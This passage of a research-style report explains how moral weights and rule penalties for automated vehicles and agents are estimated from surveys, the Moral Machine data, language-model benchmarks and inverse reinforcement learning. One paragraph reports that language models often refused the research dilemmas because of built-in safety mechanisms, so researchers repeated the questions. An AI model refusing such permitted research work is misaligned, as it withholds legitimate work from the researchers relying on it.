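The rate of 1.6 compares the full range of legality with only part of the range of harm, so it doesn't show that the students cared more about traffic law than about life. The 1.87 covers everything from obeying every rule to running a red light. The 1.15 covers only the difference between disabling someone and killing them, because every action in a critical task did one or the other. A like-for-like comparison would need the whole step from no harm to death, which nobody can calculate from this survey. The two models give the first and last parts of that step, but not the part from minor to severe injury. An analyst also can't simply add coefficients from both models, because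 each model's scale depends on how consistently people answered its tasks.

Gros and colleagues deliberately never put severe and mild harm in the same task. They expected participants to avoid severe harm whatever else was at stake, which would have revealed little about the other attributes. Their goal function instead starts with a fixed rule that if only one action falls in the lower harm group, the vehicle takes it. The vehicle compares scores only when both actions fall in the same group.

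This rule was based on the answers of ten participants in a pilot study. It is plausible, and the main study gives it some indirect support. Every participant said that physical harm should always count, while only 13% said the same of legality and 21% said legality should never count. Still, no choice in the main survey tested the rule, even though it settles the conflict a designer would most want to know about. It allows the vehicle to commit any violation to turn a severe injury into a minor one.

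A real vehicle would also have to apply the rule to risks. Suppose swerving across a red light would prevent a 2% chance of a disabling injury. The survey described every injury as certain, so someone would still have to decide whether a 2% chance makes the situation critical. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle would need such thresholds and might misclassify cases near them. The choice of threshold could matter more than any of the estimated coefficients, because crossing it switches the vehicle from comparing weights to applying an absolute priority.

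Even as a comparison between disabling and killing, the figure of 1.6 is unreliable. In the critical model, crossing into a bus lane carries a larger penalty than speeding past houses or the step from severe injury to death. The model predicts that 64% of participants would choose a legal action that kills someone over an otherwise identical action that crosses into a bus lane and disables them, which is very hard to believe.

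The likely reason is that there were too few critical tasks. Apart from "no choice" answers, each task yields one percentage, the share of participants who preferred the first action to the second. In the ambulance survey, two percentages were enough to find two unknowns. Here, 12 percentages must determine 14 steps between levels, as well as any tendency to favour the action shown first. The remaining information must come from "no choice" answers, which made up only 3.4% of responses across the survey. The non-critical model has 18 percentages for 16 steps, which is better but still barely enough. It predicts that 53% of participants would have the vehicle run a red light to spare someone a minor injury, but that is too close to half to show which option they preferred.

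With so little information, errors in the estimates are strongly related. The correlation between the estimated coefficients for moderate and severe violations is 0.93, so if one is too large, the other probably is too. This correlation describes how the estimates' sampling errors move together, which depends heavily on which levels appeared in the same tasks. Gros and colleagues interpret it as a sign that participants grouped legal breaches together in their minds, but it would not by itself show how people think about the law.

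### What the accuracy figure covers

Gros and colleagues tested their approach with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the answers into five parts, fitted the models to four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. On average, they correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between two actions, with a range from 57.5% to 66.6%.

This figure doesn't validate the penalties in the table, because it comes from simpler models. To reduce the correlations, Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several levels, including the moderate infraction in the critical model, which left about 14 coefficients in each model. They also appear to have split the data into training and test sets by answer, so the models had usually been trained on other people's answers to the same task. This tests how well the models predict new answers to tasks in the training data, whereas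 a vehicle would constantly encounter new combinations of harm and illegality.

Whether 63.8% is a good result depends on how much the participants agreed. Guessing would give 50%, but if participants split 65 to 35 on a typical task, no model with a single set of weights could predict more than 65% of their answers. Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.29. The accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement among the students as much as the quality of the model.

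Rho-squared, the other measure of fit, is less informative than it looks. Gros and colleagues report 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one, and describe both as strong. But rho-squared measures improvement over a model that gives all three options an equal chance. A model based only on how rarely people picked "no choice" would already score about 0.26.

### A penalty for the trade itself

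The models so far let a large enough gain on one attribute make up for any loss on another. Yet some people object to certain trades in themselves, such as accepting more deaths in return for lower taxes. Psychologists call an exchange of a "sacred" value such as life for a "secular" one such as money a taboo trade-off. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added a term for this to the logit model:

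V = (weighted sum of the changes) + τ × T

T is 1 if an option makes a sacred attribute worse and a secular one better than in the status quo, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient, τ, should be negative if people dislike such trades. Spending money to save lives leaves T at 0, because the taboo applies in only one direction. τ therefore has the form of a penalty for breaking a rule against trading lives for money.

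Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters whether they supported each of 16 transport plans. Each plan raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries nationwide by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The plans covered every combination of these changes, and nine included at least one taboo trade-off. The researchers had hoped to estimate a separate penalty for each kind of taboo trade-off, such as more deaths for lower tax or more injuries for shorter travel time, but they could estimate only one general penalty from the data.

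That penalty was 0.44, not far below the 0.57 that people attached to 20 more minutes of travel. Its standard error was 0.23, so it was significant only on a one-sided test. When the model included the penalty, preventing one death a year offset about €39 in annual tax for each car owner, down from about €48 without it. In the simpler model, the weight on deaths had included some of people's dislike of the trade.

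The new penalty term also improved the predictions slightly, reducing the average error for the nine plans with taboo trade-offs from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points. But the plan that broke the taboo most thoroughly, with lower taxes and shorter journeys but more injuries and deaths, had 29% support, while the model predicted 21% without the penalty and 24% with it. This is awkward for the theory, because people objected less than either model predicted. Letting the penalty vary between people along a bell curve improved the fit considerably, but the fitted curve implies that about a third of people are attracted to taboo trade-offs. This suggests that the term also reflects something else.

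A later study found a much larger effect on the exchange rate. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, analysed choices by 708 Dutch respondents between health insurance policies. The policies differed in the monthly premium and in how many patients would die because of inadequate cover. Without a taboo penalty, saving 1,000 lives was worth €1.98 a month. With one, it was worth only €0.57, but a policy that cut premiums at the cost of lives carried a further penalty worth €20.26, however many lives it cost. (The penalty was €9.23 if premiums rose, but by less than under the other policy.)

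The required saving can therefore be larger in either model, depending on the number of deaths. If a premium cut would cause 5,000 deaths, the saving needed to offset them is €9.90 a month in the simple model and about €23 in the model with the penalty. If it would cause 20,000 deaths, the figures are about €40 and €32. An exchange rate should be used only with the formula that produced it. An engineer who took the €0.57 and left out the penalty would value lives at less than a third of what the simple model gives, even though both models describe the same answers.

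The same penalty also does not appear in every setting. In a second experiment by Smeele and colleagues, 691 people chose between organ transplant policies that traded premiums against deaths and patients' quality of life. The average taboo penalty was indistinguishable from zero.

Whether a taboo penalty belongs in a machine's objective depends on what it measures. Chorus and colleagues say theirs describes how people choose, and note that citizens may not feel the discomfort of a taboo trade-off if a government imposes a policy without consulting them. Likewise, if the penalty reflects respondents' reluctance to make the choice themselves, it has no obvious place in the objective of an automated vehicle that makes the choice for them. It does belong there if it reflects a belief that the trade is wrong. Respondents would choose the same way in either case, so researchers would have to ask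 for their reasons.

### Separate weights for separate groups

The low agreement among the Dutch students raises the question of whether one set of weights can represent them at all. Freedman's revised kidney model dealt with disagreement by letting weights vary along a bell curve. A latent-class model instead assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights. The analyst fits the weights and the size of each group at the same time:

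P(i) = sum over the classes of (share of the class) × P(i, using that class's weights)

The model infers each respondent's class from their pattern of answers. Smeele and colleagues compared models with two to five classes and chose three for the insurance survey.

| Share of respondents | Value of saving 1,000 lives, per month | Penalty for cutting premiums at the cost of lives |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | €0.17 | €6.84 |
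| 31% | €2.98 | €38.29 |
| 52% | €0.43 | €16.91 |

The second class valued lives at more than 17 times the rate of the first, a difference that the whole-sample estimate of €0.57 does not show. The results are weaker evidence that everyone dislikes taboo trade-offs, because Smeele and colleagues set a class's penalty to zero if it was significantly positive. They reasoned that liking such trades would contradict the theory and might only reflect careless answers.

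Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) proposed using latent classes to represent an AI system's moral uncertainty. The system has a separate set of weights for each class and can use the class's share as its degree of confidence in those weights. It still needs a way to turn the different sets of weights into a decision.

The insurance classes show how much this matters. Suppose the system has to decide how much to spend to save 1,000 lives, ignoring the taboo penalties. If each class votes in proportion to its size, a majority will support spending up to €0.43 a month. If the system multiplies each class's coefficients by its share and adds them up, the limit is €0.66. But this gives the largest class little influence because its coefficients are small, which could mean that its members care less about both lives and premiums or that they answered less consistently. Converting each class's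 weights to euros before averaging avoids that problem but raises the limit to €1.18, mainly because of the 31% who put the highest value on lives. All three limits come from the same fitted model, so a better fit to the survey answers would not show which one to use.

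## Can the Moral Machine's millions of answers serve as weights?

The Dutch vehicle experiment had 87 participants and too few tasks to produce reliable penalties. A far larger collection of answers about automated vehicles already existed from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in June 2016. Visitors decided which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers now use the results as a benchmark for language models.

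### How the website built its dilemmas

Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters such as a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve tested six attributes (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. In a gender dilemma, for example, one group might be a man and a boy, and the other a woman and a girl. In a number dilemma, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one plus up to four more.

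The website also randomly varied whether a group would die if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing on green, on red or with no signal. This made about 26 million possible dilemmas. One group was always certain to die, so nobody can tell from the answers how people would weigh a risk of death.

Awad and colleagues summarized the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure that *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* introduced. It is the average difference that an attribute makes to a group's chance of being spared:

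AMCE = average of [P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, without it)]

The average covers the combinations of other features that the two groups could have. An AMCE of 0 means the attribute made no difference on average, and 1 means it always decided which group was spared. For youth it was 0.49. Since every age dilemma had a younger and an older group, respondents must have spared the younger one about 74.5% of the time and the older one 25.5%.

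The respondents were whoever chose to visit the website. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, the five largest effects changed little. Reweighting can't correct for other ways that people who seek out a game about fatal crashes differ from the general population.

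Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for 130 countries and sorted the countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women.

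### The two attributes closest to rules

Respondents worldwide most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preference for sparing people who were crossing legally came fourth, and Awad and colleagues call it moderate. In their country-level charts, most effects are between about 0.25 and 0.45 for legality and between about 0.4 and 0.6 for sparing more characters. Staying on course had an effect of only 0.06, so respondents chose it about 53% of the time. The preference for sparing the lawful was similar in all three country clusters, but weaker in poorer countries and those with weaker legal institutions.

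A designer can't use the Moral Machine's legality effect as a penalty for breaking rules, because the pedestrians broke the law and the car did not. It is closer to a discount on the lives of jaywalkers. In the Dutch experiment by Gros and colleagues, by contrast, the vehicle itself ran the red light. The Moral Machine's effect for staying on course is a better match for a rule penalty, since a rule against actively killing someone would apply to the car's own behaviour. But the same effect of 0.06 would arise if 6% of respondents always chose to stay on course and the other 94% didn't care whether the car did, or if everyone had a very slight preference for it.

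The effect sizes also depend on how the website paired the groups. In the age dilemmas, young characters always faced older ones. If half of those dilemmas had paired two young groups, the age effect would have halved to about 0.25, because one young group would have lived and the other died whatever respondents chose. Awad and colleagues also expect that adding such pairings would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of number unchanged and increase the effects of legality and staying on course.

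### Why an average effect is not an exchange rate

Dividing the AMCE for legality by the AMCE for number does not give the number of lives that offset one illegal crossing, as an example with two imaginary towns shows. Residents choose between a lawful group and a group of jaywalkers, and one group is larger by either one or three people. The four combinations of larger group and margin are equally common. In Town A, everyone spares the lawful group unless the jaywalkers outnumber it by more than two. In Town B, half of the residents always spare the lawful group, while the other half ignore the signal and spare the larger group.

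| Larger group | Town A: spare the lawful | Town B: spare the lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, by three | 100% | 100% |
| Lawful, by one | 100% | 100% |
| Jaywalkers, by one | 100% | 50% |
| Jaywalkers, by three | 0% | 50% |

In both towns, residents spare the lawful group 75% of the time and the jaywalkers 25%, so the AMCE for legality is 0.5. They also spare the larger group 75% of the time, so the AMCE for number is also 0.5 and the ratio of the two is 1. But everyone in Town A has an exchange rate of two lives, while half of Town B would not favour the jaywalkers for any number of extra lives and the other half would do so for just one. A car that followed Town A's rule would satisfy everyone there, but in Town B it would go against half of the residents whenever the jaywalkers outnumbered the lawful group.

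AMCEs also depend on which dilemmas people see. If the groups in Town A always differed by one person, residents would always spare the lawful group, so the effect of legality would be 1 and the effect of number would be 0. If the groups always differed by three, the two effects would swap, even though residents' views had not changed.

This matters for the Moral Machine because the two groups were the same size in ten of the 13 dilemmas in a session, so most of the choices behind the legality effect did not set the law against a greater number of lives. Even in the dilemmas about number, the extra characters could include a dog or a cat. The published averages can't replace an analysis of the dilemmas in which the jaywalkers were the larger group. Awad and colleagues have published the raw data, so an analyst could pick out those dilemmas and fill in a table like the one above. Even if only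 one answer in a hundred came from such a dilemma, there would be almost 400,000 of them.

An AMCE also doesn't necessarily show what most people want. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that it can even indicate the opposite of the majority's preference. Suppose that 60% of respondents spare the larger group, and favour passengers over pedestrians only when the groups are of equal size. The other 40% always spare the pedestrians. If the groups are of equal size in a quarter of the dilemmas, the effect of being a passenger is 0.25 for the 60% and −1 for the 40%. The AMCE is the average, 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.25, which looks like a public preference for pedestrians.

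*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, however much voters differ. The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses. A candidate can use the AMCE to learn how many votes an attribute will gain on average, but a car's designer needs to know how people would trade off the attributes in the particular dilemma the car faces.

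### Estimating weights for individuals

The raw answers can also yield weights directly. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted a logit choice model that scores each outcome as a weighted sum of the features of the characters it spares. They reduced the characters and their circumstances to 18 features, such as being young, old or a doctor. Crossing on red counts once for each person who does it. For example, if each life adds 1 to the score and each person crossing on red subtracts 0.4, sparing three jaywalkers scores 1.8 and sparing two lawful pedestrians scores 2. The exchange rate is then 0.4 lives per jaywalker, which cannot be calculated from the AMCEs.

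Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model. Like Freedman's revised kidney model, it assumes that individuals' weights follow a bell curve, here centred on the average for a group such as a country. It estimates the group's averages, the spread around them and each person's weights together. If a respondent's answers give little information about how she values doctors, her estimated weight will be close to the group's. Her answers about one feature can also help the model estimate her weight on another. If people in the group who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, her choices about infants help to estimate her weight on pregnancy.

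Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They report that it outperformed three simpler models: one with shared weights for each character, one with shared weights for the abstract features, and one that treated every respondent separately. Their model became more accurate as the sample grew, but the one that treated people separately did not, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's.

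Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracy rates without stating them in the text, and the comparison shows only that their model was better than simpler ones. The website also provides little evidence of how consistent people's answers were, since visitors were extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice. Response times provide some indirect support for the model. A sample of 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model's estimate of their chance of swerving was near 50%, as one would expect if the fitted scores reflect how hard the choice was.

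The model comes closer than the AMCE to what a designer needs, but it tends to make unusual respondents look more typical than they are. Each person gives so few answers that the group average strongly influences their estimated weights. For the resident of Town B who would never favour a jaywalker, the model would estimate a large but finite penalty for jaywalking. Kim and colleagues also leave open how to combine different people's weights into one decision.

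### What people choose when they can ask for equal treatment

Respondents on the Moral Machine had no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the website therefore found preferences for unequal treatment that people don't hold. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to choose which group to save, as on the website, and their answers closely matched the website's results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

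When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. A logit model fitted to the forced choices would give women a weight about 2 higher than men, despite this preference for equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives.

In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers point out that the options to save one group mentioned killing the other, while the option to treat them equally did not. In a second study of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray replaced the equal-treatment option with one to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for this option was at least 16 percentage points lower on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. The main exception was legality, the attribute that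 most resembles a rule, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding and the most common answer therefore differed between the two studies. The samples also differed, so the wording may not be the only reason.

The Moral Machine team also argues that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. The team also cites sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 dilemmas. The age slider ran from always saving the young to always saving the old, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the middle was not the most common position for species, number, age or legality. It was the most common for the four attributes with weak effects in the dilemmas and for social status, even though the same users' choices had favoured people of higher status.

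These sliders started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle, which would have encouraged people to stay consistent with those choices. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question, but the starting point could still have influenced where they moved it. The result for status is more convincing because people moved the slider away from what their own choices implied.

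Equal treatment is also hard to represent as a weight that people have traded against others, because it requires leaving a feature out of the score, as German guidelines for automated driving require for personal features. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people chose a car that based its decisions only on factors such as the number of lives and whether it would have to swerve, rather than one that also used age, gender and status. Designers can meet this demand by removing those features before they fit any weights. For legality, the two sides' data leave it unclear whether the public wants it to have a weight at all.

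### Language models and the same dilemmas

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 language model configurations on up to 10,000 such dilemmas each. He calculated all nine AMCEs for each model and measured their Euclidean distance from the human figures. Larger models were closer to people, but the distance fell by only about 21% with each tenfold increase in parameters, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and this difference was greater among smaller models.

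A small distance shows that a model's average choices resemble those of the website's visitors. The distance counts every attribute equally, so a model that is 0.1 off on all nine has a distance of 0.3, the same as a model that matches the visitors exactly on eight and is 0.3 off on legality. The second model might hardly distinguish jaywalkers from anyone else. Because the comparison uses AMCEs, a model that chose like Town A's residents would also match Town B perfectly. Takemoto cautions that the human figures mostly reflect Western respondents and that it is not yet known whether a smaller distance means better judgment in practice.

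A model that matches the worldwide average may still not reflect the views of a particular country. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) changed the question from whom to spare to whom a robot should help first. They collected 57,600 decisions from four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The models largely failed to reproduce the differences between countries. In choices between larger and smaller groups, they often favoured the larger one so consistently that the differences disappeared. Ng and Kasneci tested only number, age and status, so their results don't show how the models treat rules. They also acknowledge that preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to a robot's choice of whom to help.

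A model may make the same choices as people for different reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. The models' reasoning before a choice referred more often to duties and principles, such as protecting the vulnerable, while their explanations afterward referred more often to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. A model's explanation of its choice is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it put on a rule.

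Models may also decline to choose. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused the dilemmas in initial testing because of their built-in safety mechanisms. Samway and colleagues repeated a question up to ten times if a model refused or, more often, answered in the wrong format. Repeating the question is a practical way to get complete data, but a refusal may be the closest a model can come to the equal treatment that Bigman and Gray's respondents asked for. Discarding refusals makes the models' answers comparable with the website's because neither set then includes rejections of both options.

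## Can weights be inferred from what people do?

Survey answers depend on which options researchers offer, as the dispute over equal treatment shows. Records of behaviour seem to avoid this problem, because people choose among the options they actually face. The standard way to infer weights from these records is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts with behaviour and infers a reward that would make it optimal, or at least likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward. *AI Ethics*, a blog post by Daniel Kasenberg, presents IRL as attractive because a robot could watch people and work out the reward behind what they do, so nobody would have to write down every norm or keep retuning a reward by hand.

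### From behaviour to weights

Suppose an ambulance service logs what its drivers do at red lights. A widely used version of the method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that people take a course of action more often the higher it scores:

probability of a course of action ∝ e^(its score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With two options, the formula is the logit choice model that turned survey percentages into weights. A course of action can also be a whole journey, in which running one red light changes when the ambulance reaches the next light, so the analyst needs a model of the environment that shows where each action leads.

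The software starts with a guess at the weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares this with the log. For a rule penalty, each correction has the form

new penalty = old penalty + step size × (predicted violations − observed violations)

If the current penalty implies three violations per shift but the drivers commit only one, the method raises the penalty. It keeps adjusting the penalty until the two counts agree. Many probability distributions over journeys would match the observed counts, so the method picks the one with the most entropy, which assumes the least about everything else.

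### Different weights, same routes

Without further assumptions, IRL has no unique answer. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it fits any observed behavior. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that always picks action a over b and c. Its choices don't show how it ranks b against c. The maximum-entropy assumption helps only when people sometimes take their second or third choice, because how often they take each option is then evidence of how much they value it.

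The same researchers tested how well IRL recovers weights when the true weights are known. One of their two test environments, Roadworld, has 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's network. Simulated drivers chose routes according to their weights on sustainability (using little fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (saving time). The algorithm had the drivers' complete policy, meaning the road they would take from every point, rather than a sample of trips, so more data could not have improved its estimates.

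| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver with true weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency values comfort about half as much as efficiency. Under the learned weights, comfort counts 0.9 times as much as efficiency, and the driver also appears to care about fuel. Yet the learned weights produced the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties between equally good routes. The average route scored −6.80 on sustainability and −4.82 on efficiency under both sets of weights. On comfort, it scored −8.99 under the true weights and −8.86 under the learned ones, a difference that Holgado-Sánchez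 and colleagues attribute to randomly drawn starting points and ties.

They attribute the wrong weights to a correlation between values, like the one between age and waiting time that could mislead a kidney model. In Roadworld, cars use less fuel on faster roads, so the algorithm can shift weight between sustainability and efficiency without changing any prediction. Once its predicted routes match the driver's, the algorithm stops adjusting the weights, so the final estimate depends partly on the initial weights.

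In the other environment, simulated firefighters weighed professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives whatever the danger), which is close to weighing a rule against an outcome. The algorithm recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.400 and 0.600. The two values conflict more often than fuel and time do, but the way the firefighters chose probably mattered too. They chose at random, with better actions more likely, so how often they took a second-best action showed how much worse they considered it. The Roadworld drivers always took the best route, so their choices didn't provide this information.

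Wrong weights can predict choices correctly in the environment where they were learned and still fail in another. Suppose a fast road saves one unit of time and one unit of fuel but reduces comfort by 1.2 units. If the driver's true weights are 0.67 for time, 0 for fuel and 0.33 for comfort, the fast road scores 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27 higher than the slow one. With the learned weights, it scores 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.49 = 0.11 higher, so the prediction is correct. Now suppose she switches to an electric car, which uses half a unit more energy on the fast road. She still takes that road, because she gives energy no weight. But the learned weights give 0.45 − 0.07 − 0.49 = −0.11, so a system that relied on them would send her down the slow road.

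The last column of the table hints at this. Even within Roadworld, the learned weights for this driver were wrong about one in twenty random pairs of routes, although they correctly predicted every route she would actually take. A designer who checks only whether a system reproduces the observed behaviour would miss these errors.

### Learning a rule penalty from demonstrations

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, applied maximum-entropy IRL directly to rules. Their opening question is much like the ambulance driver's: should people always follow traffic rules, or break the speed limit in an emergency? They assume that the analyst knows the reward for the task itself and has demonstrations from an agent that also respects some unstated rules. Their method attributes the difference to penalties:

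reward with rules = known task reward − learned penalties

They call the rules "soft constraints" because an agent can break one by taking a penalty. This is the usual form of the rule penalty. The method fits the penalties alongside a known task reward, so they are already in that reward's units and the engineer doesn't have to convert them, as she would with a penalty from a survey.

The researchers tested the method on random grids of 81 squares. Each move lost the agent 4 points, or about 5.7 if diagonal, and reaching the goal earned 10. Certain squares and colours carried a hidden penalty of 50, so the agent did better to make up to about twelve extra moves than to commit a violation. One move in ten failed and sent the agent in a random direction. As the number of demonstrations rose towards 100, errors fell sharply, and the method almost never reported a constraint that didn't exist.

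These results measure how well the method finds rules more than how well it weighs them. Glazier and colleagues converted each penalty into a probability that the square or colour was constrained, and counted errors in those probabilities. They did not report how close the estimated penalties came to 50, and because every true penalty was the same, the tests can't show whether the method distinguishes a serious violation from a trivial one. Behaviour may not contain that information anyway. If an agent can always avoid a violation by making two or three extra moves, its record gives only a lower limit on the penalty.

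Glazier and colleagues then asked how an agent should combine the goal with the learned rules. The obvious way is a weighted average. One policy ignores the rules, another takes the penalties into account, and the agent picks each action with the average of the two policies' probabilities. The alternative they propose uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people deliberate. At each moment the decision-maker attends to only one consideration, here either the goal or the rules, and the weights determine how often each gets attention. She compares every option with the others on that consideration and updates a running total:

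new preference = feedback × old preference + momentary advantage

The feedback term makes earlier preferences fade slightly and lets similar options suppress each other. After a set number of steps, or when one option's total reaches a threshold, she chooses the option with the highest total.

People often prefer a middle option to either extreme, which psychologists call the compromise effect. This deliberation model can reproduce the effect in cases where a weighted average of policies can't. Suppose an ambulance can wait at the light, edge through slowly or drive straight through. A policy that ignores the rule picks these options with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and one that respects it picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two gives edging through a probability of 1/3. The other two options share the remaining 2/3, so edging through can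 never be the single most likely choice. In the deliberation model, it is the most likely choice with attention weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

On 100 random grids, agents using the deliberation model took shorter paths, broke fewer rules and incurred lower penalties than agents using the weighted average. Part of this advantage comes from how the models select actions, not from how they handle trade-offs. Even when all the weight is on one policy, the deliberation model always takes that policy's best action, while the weighted average picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities. The test also can't show that the trade-offs were human-like, because the demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy. Glazier and colleagues planned to run experiments with people next.

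### Adding questions to demonstrations

One way to deal with the ambiguity of behaviour is to ask people about it. *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns the relevant considerations from demonstrations and their weights from pairwise comparisons. It first runs IRL separately on each demonstrator to learn one reward per demonstrator, and can also include a hand-written reward for the main task. The total score is the weighted sum of these rewards.

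*MORAL* keeps a probability distribution over all the possible weights instead of a single estimate. It starts by treating all non-negative weights up to a fixed overall size as equally probable. It then shows the respondent two examples of the agent's recent behaviour, asks which is better and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × p(answer 1 | w) × p(answer 2 | w) × …

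Here w is a set of weights, and p(answer | w) comes from the logit choice model. For example, suppose only two sets of weights are possible and they are equally probable. The respondent prefers the first of two examples of behaviour, which scores one point higher than the second under set A and one point lower under set B. Her answer had a probability of 73% under A and 27% under B, so A is now 73% probable. A second answer of the same kind raises this to 88%. The agent then trains for a while on the average of the distribution, and the respondent next compares the pair of examples from its new behaviour that is expected to rule out the most weights, much as in active learning for surveys.

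Peschl and colleagues first tried this in Emergency, a grid of 36 squares with six people to rescue and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The hand-written reward gave 0.1 points for each step at the extinguisher and nothing for rescuing anyone. The reward for rescues came from 50 demonstrations by a trained agent that saved as many people as it could. A program answered the questions, always preferring the run that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the run with more time at the extinguisher.

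After 10 questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire than it could have. After 25 questions, it closely matched the program's preferences, saving 5.8 people on average and spending about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An older method that learns the whole reward from comparisons saved almost as many people after 1,000 questions but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so the difference reflects both the information *MORAL* was given in advance and how well it learns.

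The answering program would never give up a rescue for any amount of firefighting, so it has no finite exchange rate between the two. In a world that lasts only 75 steps, any large enough weight on rescues should produce the same behaviour. The 25 answers were therefore enough to find suitable behaviour, but they couldn't have established a rate that would hold in a longer emergency.

The answers were also perfectly consistent, unlike human answers. In a second, larger environment called Delivery, the researchers replaced some answers with random ones. The gap between the agent's behaviour and the intended priorities rose sharply when 10% of answers were random, then grew more slowly as that share increased. Well-chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with no random answers.

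In Delivery, an agent must deliver packages and can also help people, clean dirty tiles and avoid breaking vases. One demonstrator helped and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues prove that when all the components come from demonstrators, the weights determine how closely the agent's behaviour follows each demonstrator's, so a weight here means something different from a weight on a rule. They also tried to corrupt an agent trained on these two demonstrators by having the program always pick the run that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking them and the weights couldn't be negative.

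Peschl and colleagues present this as a safeguard against malicious answers, and note that it works only if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour. The same mechanism would also preserve a bad habit that all the demonstrators share. If they had all driven above the speed limit, a respondent who wanted the agent to obey the limit could at best move the weight to the slowest driver.

Comparisons are also only a partial remedy if analysts collect them all in advance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, studying whole societies, learned rewards from simulated firefighters' comparisons of a fixed set of examples. These rewards correctly predicted 91.5% of held-out comparisons, but agents trained on them behaved very badly, scoring up to 45 points below the best achievable score. When the algorithm kept collecting comparisons of the behaviour its agents were learning, the rewards predicted 96.8%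 correctly and the largest shortfall was only 0.1. Training searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, including behaviour nobody has compared, so a few errors in the reward can matter far more than the overall accuracy suggests.

### Temptation or judgment?

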